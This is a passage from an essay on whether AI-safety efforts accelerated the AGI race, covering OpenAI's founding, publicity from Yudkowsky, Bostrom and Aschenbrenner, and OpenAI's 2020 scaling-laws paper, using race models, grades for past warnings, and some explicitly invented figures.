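and founding OpenAI lowers the risk if q is greater than D/(D + g). The last row of the next table sets g at 5 points, an invented figure, and leaves out the benefit of stopping Google.

| | Second laboratory, low enmity | Second laboratory, high enmity | Third laboratory, low enmity | Third laboratory, high enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added disaster risk, in points | 10 | 42 | 4 | 11 |
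| How bad Google's win must be, relative to disaster | 18% | 59% | 26% | 85% |
| How likely a replacement rival must be, if OpenAI is 5 points safer | 66% | 89% | 47% | 70% |

A founder could reasonably have held those probabilities and thought another serious attempt at AGI more likely than not, since large companies had plenty of money and were hiring AI researchers. But the founders could not count the same company twice. If Facebook was already a competitor, the columns for a third laboratory apply to OpenAI, and Facebook can't also be the rival that OpenAI replaced.

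A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI had no way to keep the other rival from entering too. If that rival also appears, OpenAI is an extra laboratory after all and has the effect of a third or fourth competitor. The inevitability argument therefore needs a reason why founding one laboratory would prevent the founding of another. OpenAI could have hired most of the available researchers or used up the money of the few donors who cared, but neither would have stopped a company the size of Facebook.

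Every group that enters can also use this argument to excuse itself. For example, two laboratories might be racing at high enmity while three groups each consider starting another. Each group is 90% sure that somebody else would take its place if it stayed out, so it counts only a tenth of the risk it adds. All three go ahead, and the risk rises from 42% to 67%, but by their own counts they have added only about 2.5 percentage points in total. Each group correctly expected others to enter but wrongly assumed that its own entry would keep somebody else out.

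New laboratories kept appearing after Anthropic and xAI. The timeline in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Black Forest Labs, which started in Germany in 2024, and AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched in Paris in 2026 with €890 million. This makes it more plausible that DeepMind would have faced a rival without OpenAI. It is also evidence against replacement, because OpenAI didn't use up the supply of founders. The evidence is weak on both points, because OpenAI's own success attracted much of the later money, and none of that money was available in 2015.

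A founder could have tested the argument by naming the person or company that would otherwise have done it and explaining what would make them stop. If the founder can't name anyone, q is probably lower than the founder thinks. If the founder can, they could offer to join that person or company, which is close to the merger that Armstrong and colleagues recommended.

### What later models changed

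In most of the more recent models, adding laboratories makes the race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

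With three laboratories, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates a risk of 53% for two laboratories and 81% for four or five. A lone laboratory would behave as several would under a common rule, so the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. As in the older model, most of the increase in risk comes from adding the second laboratory. The percentages are no more reliable than the scenario they are based on.

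Gan holds each laboratory's computing power fixed, so each new laboratory adds to the total. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, and still find that the companies shift towards speed and raise the risk. However, they find that a cautious public entrant can make things better in some circumstances. As a nonprofit, OpenAI might have claimed to be similar to such an entrant, but getting into a bidding war with DeepMind for staff does not seem cautious.

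Gan also concludes that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom had expected openness to tighten the race, because more competitors would be close to the front. Both can be right, because Gan's result depends on everyone publishing everything immediately, and a delay or some private research brings the race back. OpenAI planned to become more secretive as it approached AGI, the opposite of what Gan's mechanism requires.

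The biggest change in the later models is that close rivals don't always race. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are exactly level drop all precautions, and disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, and level firms both pause if AI is only slightly ahead of safety but race if it is far ahead. Faster progress on safety favours pausing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also find that near-equal rivals are the most tempted to race, but that both will pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. This corresponds to low enmity in the 2013 model, where enmity is how bad a team considers a rival's win compared with a disaster. Persuading DeepMind and OpenAI that the danger was real might therefore have done more good than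 changing the number of laboratories.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller countries. Models with two fixed players can show when rivals race, but not what happens when a third enters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject two assumptions that OpenAI's founders shared with the 2013 model. They doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, a Google win would be less frightening. They also deny that a rival's decision to race is fixed. They argue that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that such certainty is rarely justified and one's own choices affect what the opponent does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence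 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this argument to governments. They write that American politicians say a race with China is already under way, although China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that acting on this belief could provoke the race.

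## Publicising the strategic importance of AGI

Some of the people who now want to win a race to AGI first heard about AGI from people trying to warn them. If AGI could determine who rules the world, an ambitious listener has reason both to fear it and to build it first. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, makes the harshest version of this complaint in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, arguing that there would probably be no race without the people who warned that AGI could kill everyone.

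This charge covers several messages that could have different effects. A listener might learn that AGI is possible, that it is dangerous, or that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such dominance a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Someone who hears only about the danger might fund safety research or stay out of the field. Building AGI looks like the safe choice only to someone who also believes the first builder could dominate, or who distrusts whoever is ahead.

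### From the Singularity Summit to OpenAI

Yudkowsky promoted AGI long before he became its best-known opponent. In 2001 he started a mailing list, SL4, whose stated topics included ways to accelerate the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. If the list sped up AI in those years, that was therefore hardly a backfire. In 2006 he, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that covered the dangers of AGI as well as its promise.

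DeepMind found its first investor through the 2010 Summit, where Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke shortly before founding the company with Mustafa Suleyman. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Torres leaves out the introduction and says Hassabis asked for money at Thiel's mansion after the conference. Either way, they met through the Summit, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.

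This step has the best evidence of any in the story. But Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they came to America looking for money, so they didn't get the idea at the Summit. Yudkowsky may have affected when they got the money, or whether they got it at all, at a time when few investors took AGI seriously. Legg had also posted on the SL4 mailing list, so Yudkowsky may have influenced him years earlier, though this is weak evidence.

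Torres also gives a crucial role to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who learned about the danger from Yudkowsky's blog posts and became an early investor in DeepMind. But Tallinn, correcting the claim that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

For OpenAI, the main evidence is a tweet by Altman on 3 February 2023, which said that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was in a position to know, since he helped make that decision. But he was writing more than seven years later, and he was needling a man who had been attacking his company. Even Torres,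 who thinks Altman was right, says he was partly trolling.

Documents from the time support a milder claim. *Superintelligence* had become a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Altman recommended it in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he mentioned the book only in parentheses, and he also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, when his adviser told him there might be only one algorithm left to find. The post is about extinction and doesn't discuss who would control AGI. Google first comes up in his email proposing the new laboratory to Musk.

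Musk gave a different account when he testified on 28 April 2026. He said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. As he remembers it, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", he told the court, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also said Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with nothing to counterbalance it.

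This story suited Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying the mission he said he founded it for. But he was interested in AI before *Superintelligence* came out. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Musk boasted to Page about his investment in DeepMind, which may have helped persuade Google to buy the company, and that he then tried and failed to buy it himself. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about six months before *Superintelligence* appeared.

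Bostrom's book probably added to Altman's alarm and perhaps to Musk's, but nothing from 2015 shows that they would not have founded a laboratory without it. Yudkowsky's influence is easier to establish, and it doesn't depend on Altman's tweet. Even if Musk is right about Page, the laboratory he wanted to counterbalance had found its first investor at the Singularity Summit.

### From *Situational Awareness* to Washington

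In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the coming decade of AI. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and electricity to beat China. Soon after, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

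That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan in July 2025 by declaring a race for global dominance. By September 2026, Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the commission's recommendation, but there is little other evidence that it did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the essay was reportedly influential in American policy circles, but they present it and the recommendation as examples of the same view, without tracing one to the other. The Manhattan Project comparison also predates the essay. Altman had used it with Musk in 2015. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence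 officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Most of the talk of an AI race predates Aschenbrenner's essay. Transformer dates American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competitors by 2018. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, twenty months before the essay was published.

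AI safety had a more direct connection with those restrictions, through the people who worked on them. According to Transformer's summary, WIRED traced the key work to several officials who had overlapped at a Washington think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy funded the think tank. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the idea spread in policy circles that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's vocabulary had reached Washington before *Situational Awareness* appeared, which is better evidence of influence than the order of events alone.

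The Trump administration's language is harder to interpret. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then its AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Officials can therefore talk about a race without believing that AGI will determine who rules. Trump's slogan is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument, but it is unclear from the slogan what the winner would gain.

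There are signs that talk of a race has done harm. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, claimed that it would let China take the lead. When the Action Plan came out a year later, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant at a meeting said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that thinking of AI as a race rewards speed over caution.

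But companies had so much to gain from the argument that their lobbyists would hardly have needed Aschenbrenner to suggest it. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

A faster race might also be less dangerous than a slow one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments can misjudge one another. Shortening that period could make war less likely, but it would also leave less time to make the systems safe. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection, in *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*.

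### Bostrom's warning to himself

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) described the danger of publicity three years before Bostrom's book. It defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. One kind is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. An enemy has countless ways of doing harm and has to search for the effective ones. Bostrom wrote that if defenders talk mostly about viruses, they show the enemy where to look.

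Bostrom applied this to his own field. Someone who thinks about existential risk may get a good idea and be tempted to share it, so such work could do more harm than good. He added that "one likes to believe" the work reduces the risk on balance.

*Information Hazards* shows that Bostrom knew of the hazard in 2011, before he published *Superintelligence*, which is more than can be shown for most of the decision-makers in these cases. It doesn't show that he weighed this flag against the benefits of the book and rejected it. In the paper, he explicitly declined to compare the harms of information with its benefits. He expected research on such risks to do more good than harm in general, but expressed this only as a hope. To weigh the book, he would have had to ask who was likely to read it and what they might do next, which he may have done in private.

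The warning was also vague about who the reader would be. Bostrom had in mind an adversary looking for a weapon, whereas Musk and Altman were frightened of a catastrophe and decided to build AGI themselves to prevent it. He identified the right harm but a different route to it, so the warning gets a grade 1. This evidence favours DiGiovanni over West on whether the drawbacks of publicity were already familiar. The field had a name for the hazard, but Bostrom's paper did not describe the route Musk and Altman took.

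Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom considered a country already far ahead in military technology. If it hurries, its discoveries leak and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner, so it might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice in *Situational Awareness*, but Bostrom was writing about weapons research and did not connect the point with publicity, so this passage is also a grade 1.

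### Szilárd and the chain reaction

By April 2014, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was studying the precedent of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb and tried to control who learned about it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the researcher Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about Szilárd.

In March 1939 Szilárd and Walter Zinn, working at Columbia University, confirmed that splitting uranium releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed, enough to make a chain reaction look possible, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, had found the same thing. Szilárd and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results quiet. Fermi wanted to publish, but accepted the majority's decision. Within a day or two they learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in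 Paris had published its results in *Nature*, and Fermi then saw no point in holding anything back. The Paris team had taken no part in the vote and was not bound by it. Anyone who tries to escape the unilateralist's curse by majority rule will face the same problem.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Grace's finished study that October. The study's two main findings suggest different answers about whether publicity is dangerous. Grace concluded that Joliot-Curie's publication had caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. But when Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939, he created a committee that does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Physics World gives the more familiar version, in which Einstein's letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

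The letter is a closer parallel to *Superintelligence* than Joliot-Curie's published measurement, because in it Szilárd and Einstein told a powerful man why a technology mattered. Someone at MIRI could have found Grace's study reassuring, but it came out more than a year after the book.

Grace's study was available to Aschenbrenner, and the letter is an even closer parallel to his essay. Szilárd worried that Germany was working on a bomb, but Grace found that the German programme ended up far behind the American one, mostly for reasons unrelated to his secrecy. Critics now suspect that America is again racing an opponent that isn't seriously competing. Transformer reported in May 2026 that China's main AI strategy did not mention AGI and that its government had not moved to centralise computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Ord (2022), in a report on the lessons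 of the atomic bomb, suggests treating that history as an account of a similar situation, not as a precise guide to this one, so Germany's failure is at most a reason to check how fast China is moving. The study scores 1 as a warning about *Situational Awareness*. It describes governments starting dangerous programmes after a publication, but that publication was a technical result.

### Race rhetoric

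Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the most direct warning about *Situational Awareness* six years before it appeared, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the narrative of an AI race from an actual race and argued that both carried risks, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. The warning was easy to find, since the paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

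*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) went further and argued that people in a race come to treat ethical considerations as impediments and drop them, whether the race is real or only a story. It concluded that AI development could become cooperative only if people stopped thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups.

| Warning | Grade for *Superintelligence* (2014) | Grade for *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Did the author know of it? |
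|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2011 | 1 | 1 | Bostrom wrote it; not established for Aschenbrenner |
| Grace's Szilárd study, October 2015 | Too late | 1 | Not established |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, February 2018 | Too late | 2 | Not established |
| *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, 2019 | Too late | 3 | Not established |

All four came after the Summit of 2010, so none could have warned Yudkowsky about helping DeepMind.

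The score of 2 for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh depends on race talk having weakened safety, and some of the evidence for that comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh himself. He co-authored the research behind the Transformer article and has called the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He may well have been right both times, but it would be better if other people judged whether his prediction came true.

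### What the publicity achieved

The same publicity helped to create the AI safety field. By the time of *Superintelligence FAQ*, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced concern, and Musk had given $10 million to study the danger. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, wanted his whole field to make these risks a central concern. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest systems for six months. Several governments now have institutes that study AI safety, and independent groups test new models. Some of the people who took the arguments seriously in 2015 later built up interpretability research and founded safety organisations.

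These beneficial effects are at least as well documented as the harmful ones, and sometimes the same person produced both. Musk, for example, gave $10 million for research on the dangers of AI and joined others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI.

A defender of the publicity can also argue that the laboratories would have been founded without it. Films had shown murderous machines for decades, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk brought up *The Terminator* when he told the jury that AI could kill everyone. Once AI began to work well, companies could see for themselves that it was valuable. But the same reasoning reduces the credit that the publicity deserves for safety research, since companies also want reliable products and would have paid for some of the research themselves. The defender has to explain why the publicity mattered more for safety than for the race. One possible answer is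 that investors look for profitable technology without prompting, but there is no market for protection against human extinction.

Keeping quiet would also have carried risks. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the secrecy infers that the idea is valuable. Silence might also have left AGI to people who saw no danger in it. Legg wrote in 2011, a year after helping to found DeepMind, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". If Musk has reported Page's views accurately, a DeepMind run by someone who agreed with Page could have been much worse. Torres would reply that the worried founders have raced anyway.

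### Applying the three methods

Few people were better placed to do a useful pre-mortem than Bostrom in early 2014. He had named the attention hazard and had just co-written a model in which extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If a colleague had asked him to imagine that his book had increased the risk from AI and explain why, he would only have had to combine these ideas to answer that rich readers would start more laboratories. That would have been a grade 2 warning. It probably would not have stopped the book, but he might have said less about dominance or shown the chapters on strategy to a smaller audience.

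A pre-mortem would almost certainly have caught the risk in 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced two people who wanted to build AGI to a man who could pay for it.

The exercise suits Aschenbrenner's essay much less well. He wanted America to build AI faster, so "America built faster" would have sounded like success. The session leader would have had to name the risk that had grown, such as losing control of AI, before anyone could list the speed Aschenbrenner recommended as a cause.

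A sign estimate for *Superintelligence* can use figures from the race model, in which a second laboratory adds 42 points of risk at high enmity and 10 at low. Suppose that the safety research inspired by the book reduces risk by an invented figure of two points. The book then does net harm if its chance of leading to a second laboratory is more than about 5% at high enmity or 20% at low. If the new laboratory would be the third, the thresholds are 18% and 50%. Bostrom could not have known in 2014 which of these applied. But he would have learned from even a rough estimate that a small chance of inspiring one rich reader could cancel out a lot of good research.

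For *Situational Awareness*, the estimate turns on how China would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view as a game. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When China's choice is fixed, America always does better by racing. But suppose that China races with probability a if America races, and with probability b if America holds back. America can then expect

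4 − 2a from racing, and 3 − 3b from holding back.

Suppose China has a 90% chance of racing if America races and a 20% chance if America holds back. Racing is then worth 2.2 to America and holding back 2.4. If the 20% rises to 30%, holding back is worth only 2.1 and racing is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the crossover point should not be taken literally. But even with payoffs chosen to represent the case for racing, America can do better by holding back if that makes China much less likely to race.

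Consulting critics would probably have done little to show that *Superintelligence* could backfire. Goertzel (2015), reviewing the book, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers. A critic with that worry would have warned that the book might slow AI down. The critic of MIRI whom West remembered from a 2015 conference would have been more useful, but Bostrom would have had to find that person before the book came out in 2014.

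Aschenbrenner's critics would have been easier to find, because his argument depended on a claim about China that specialists could check. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that its current plan fits how it saw the technology six years earlier. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less money, had little reason to bet everything on scale. Both spoke in 2026, but Sheehan thought the Party's view had been stable since about 2020, so he would probably have said much the same before June 2024. He might have been wrong, but he would have relied on different sources from Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in San Francisco.

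## Publishing the scaling results of 2020

Readers whom *Superintelligence* had convinced that AGI mattered still had little reason to think that buying more chips would produce it. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by a team mostly from OpenAI, gave them a reason (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). The team trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted unseen text. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

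They found that the loss follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data and training, the law is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, cuts the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 is 0.95. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages during 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of that size and 1.60 for one with 175 billion parameters. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens would double, from 10% to 20%.

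Similar laws held for data and computing power. Doubling the computing power cuts the loss by only 3.4%, even if the developer uses it in the best way, so halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much computing power. But the gains were dependable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening at the upper end, though they noted that this must happen eventually, and details such as a network's depth and width made little difference. A company could therefore test small models cheaply and extend the trend to estimate how a huge model would score before paying for it, and a rival with enough money could build a better model without a new idea.

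The paper also advised that developers who get ten times the computing power should make their model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its results continued the curves well beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which the curves had not predicted. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen estimated that training it cost roughly $5 million, very little by government standards, and thought that a model with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million.

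### What is known of the decision

OpenAI's page for *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) is dated 23 January 2020, so that is the evidence cut-off. Much less is known about who decided to publish, or why. According to the paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project".

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, accused Amodei in *What just happened* of having been unwilling to hold the paper back. He contrasted Amodei with people who had kept quiet about their discoveries and suffered for it. Replies pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months. One commenter had heard "from a well-placed source some years ago" that Amodei opposed publication, and asked whether Ngo had any information to the contrary.

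Ngo had only inferred Amodei's position, because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He retracted the claim, but he still found it hard to see how the paper could have been published against the team leader's wishes, and he suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei.

The retraction was right, but it doesn't establish that Amodei tried to stop the paper. An anonymous person's account, repeated by somebody else years later, is weak evidence. The claim of a delay is more specific, and would mean that OpenAI had the results by about July 2019. Even so, a delay wouldn't show the motive, because a company may hide a result to protect its lead or the public.

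OpenAI had a reputation for secrecy by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised an investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at the company's office and found that its private conduct did not match its public claims. *OpenAI Under Fire* adds that the company kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

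OpenAI may have eventually published for the reason Sutskever gave in 2016, when he defended openness "for recruitment purposes". Good researchers like to work where others can see and check their results. A laboratory that wanted to scale up its models needed such people, so it had a reason to publish even if it expected competitors to read the paper.

### How much the paper changed

Ngo believes the paper did a lot to make academic researchers see AGI as plausible. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he says he is inclined to favour scientific communication. Branwen's account from 2020 suggests that researchers were slower to take notice. GPT-3 came out four months after the scaling paper, with far more striking results, but according to Branwen it met "remarkably little interest from researchers".

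Some people already believed in scaling. Around 2018, Amodei argued in a long internal document, which he never released, that progress came mainly from more computing power. In a 2019 talk at DeepMind, Jan Leike, then a safety researcher there, predicted AGI in about six years on similar grounds. As Ngo remembers it, almost nobody at DeepMind agreed with him except Shane Legg. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published power laws for language and other tasks in 2017. In October 2019, Google released a language model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2.

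The best argument that the paper mattered is that Google had everything else it needed. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and it could easily have found $5 million. But most of its leaders seem to have lacked confidence that a much larger model would be worth the money, and the paper offered evidence on that point. It also made a prediction that GPT-3 then confirmed, which should impress a sceptic more than a curve fitted afterwards.

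But DeepMind seems to have changed course mainly because Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, which Ngo quotes, says that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving could not share this knowledge with his new colleagues, but he could tell them to improve their language research, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. They might well have done so even if Kaplan and colleagues had published nothing.

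GPT-3 also limits how much difference the paper can have made. If OpenAI had withheld the January paper but released GPT-3 as it did, competitors would have seen the same trend in May. Withholding the paper would have delayed them by at most about four months, unless they found GPT-3 convincing because of the paper's earlier prediction. To delay them much longer, OpenAI would have had to keep both results secret, but it wanted customers for GPT-3.

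### Copying GPT-3

Other groups took about two years to produce open models like GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, began coding its version in December 2020 and released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Meta released one in May with 175 billion, as many as GPT-3. BigScience, a large research collaboration, also released one, BLOOM. Companies that kept their models private or sold access to them moved faster. Google, for example, had announced a model with 540 billion parameters by April 2022.

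EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience said they wanted academics and independent researchers to be able to study large models, which OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 prevented. EleutherAI also seems to have wanted to make safety research on such models easier. These reasons have little to do with the scaling paper. They suggest that secrecy about GPT-3 had a downside too, because announcing a powerful model and then restricting it gives other people a reason to copy it.

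OpenAI's openness about its methods helped the copiers a little. EleutherAI took many of its training settings from GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for good ones at that size. One analyst estimates that this saved EleutherAI two weeks, and that knowing all the settings would save anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000. If OpenAI had also released its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. These figures are all the analyst's guesses, with wide ranges. They cover the time and money needed to copy a model, but not the effect of learning that the model was worth copying, which is the main charge against the scaling paper.

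The paper's advice on how to use computing power also turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 DeepMind published results from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of computing power. It did so by training on far more text.

| | If computing power grows tenfold, make the model | And the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
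| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times larger | 1.9 times larger | GPT-3, 1.7 tokens per parameter |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 3.2 times larger | 3.2 times larger | Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter |

For two years, anyone who followed the published advice built models that were too large for their data. That may have unintentionally slowed OpenAI's competitors slightly, and it slowed OpenAI as well. DeepMind's correction left intact the central claim that more computing power lowers the loss, and developers who followed its advice got a lower loss from the same computing power.

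### Would a later start have been safer?

Even if the paper started the race earlier, an early start might have been safer. When assessing OpenAI's record, Christiano argued that a late start leaves a larger overhang, the stock of money and chips that companies can suddenly put into AI. The loss formula gives a rough comparison of the effects of cheaper computing and larger budgets. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and everyone learns about scaling four years later. The same budget then buys four times the computing power, which lowers the loss by 7%. Raising the budget from $5 million to $1 billion at unchanged prices buys 200 times the computing power and lowers the loss by 23%.

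Google could already have spent $1 billion in 2020, so most of that overhang existed before OpenAI published anything. Four more years of cheaper chips would have added much less. One reply to Ngo defends the argument on the different grounds that what matters is how many months society gets with AI that is close to dangerous, and that scarce chips will slow progress through that stage. Ngo answers that AI's success attracted enormous investment in making more chips, so the supply did not stay fixed. If that continues, an early start uses up one overhang but also attracts the investment that creates another.

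### The warnings

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness described the danger almost three years before the decision. He thought that openness was mostly good in the short term, and that laboratories could probably share their safety techniques and goals without harm. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could bring competitors so close together that the leader could not take any safety measure that slowed it down without losing. Grade 2 is slightly generous for this warning, because Bostrom was discussing openness in general and did not specifically discuss forecasts of what spending would buy. The warning does not reach grade 3 because he left open whether openness was good or bad overall.

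OpenAI had published a milder warning in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. Those concerns had already affected the release of GPT-2, but there the worry was that people would misuse the model to produce deceptive text. A paper of scaling graphs is nearly useless for that purpose, so a review that looked only for misuse would have passed it.

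The clearest warning came too late, in a LessWrong discussion of the overhang in July 2020. One person explained at length why OpenAI believed in scaling while Google and DeepMind did not. Another worried that this explanation was in effect an essay persuading other laboratories to compete. Someone replied that technology executives would hardly need help to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, and that OpenAI had given them much better evidence by letting the public try GPT-3. A third person thought that large companies change direction slowly even when the reason is obvious, as carmakers had with electric cars.

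| Warning | Timing | Grade | Did OpenAI know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's openness paper | 2017 | 2 | Not established |
| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | 1 | Yes |
| Amodei's reported objection | Before publication, if he made it | None possible, since his reasons are unknown | Yes, if he made it |
| The LessWrong comment | Six months after publication | 2 | Not established |

Someone later asked Epoch, a research group that publishes trends in AI, a similar question about whether its work hyped scale. Epoch began in 2022, so that question isn't evidence of what OpenAI could have heard in 2020.

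### People who kept quiet

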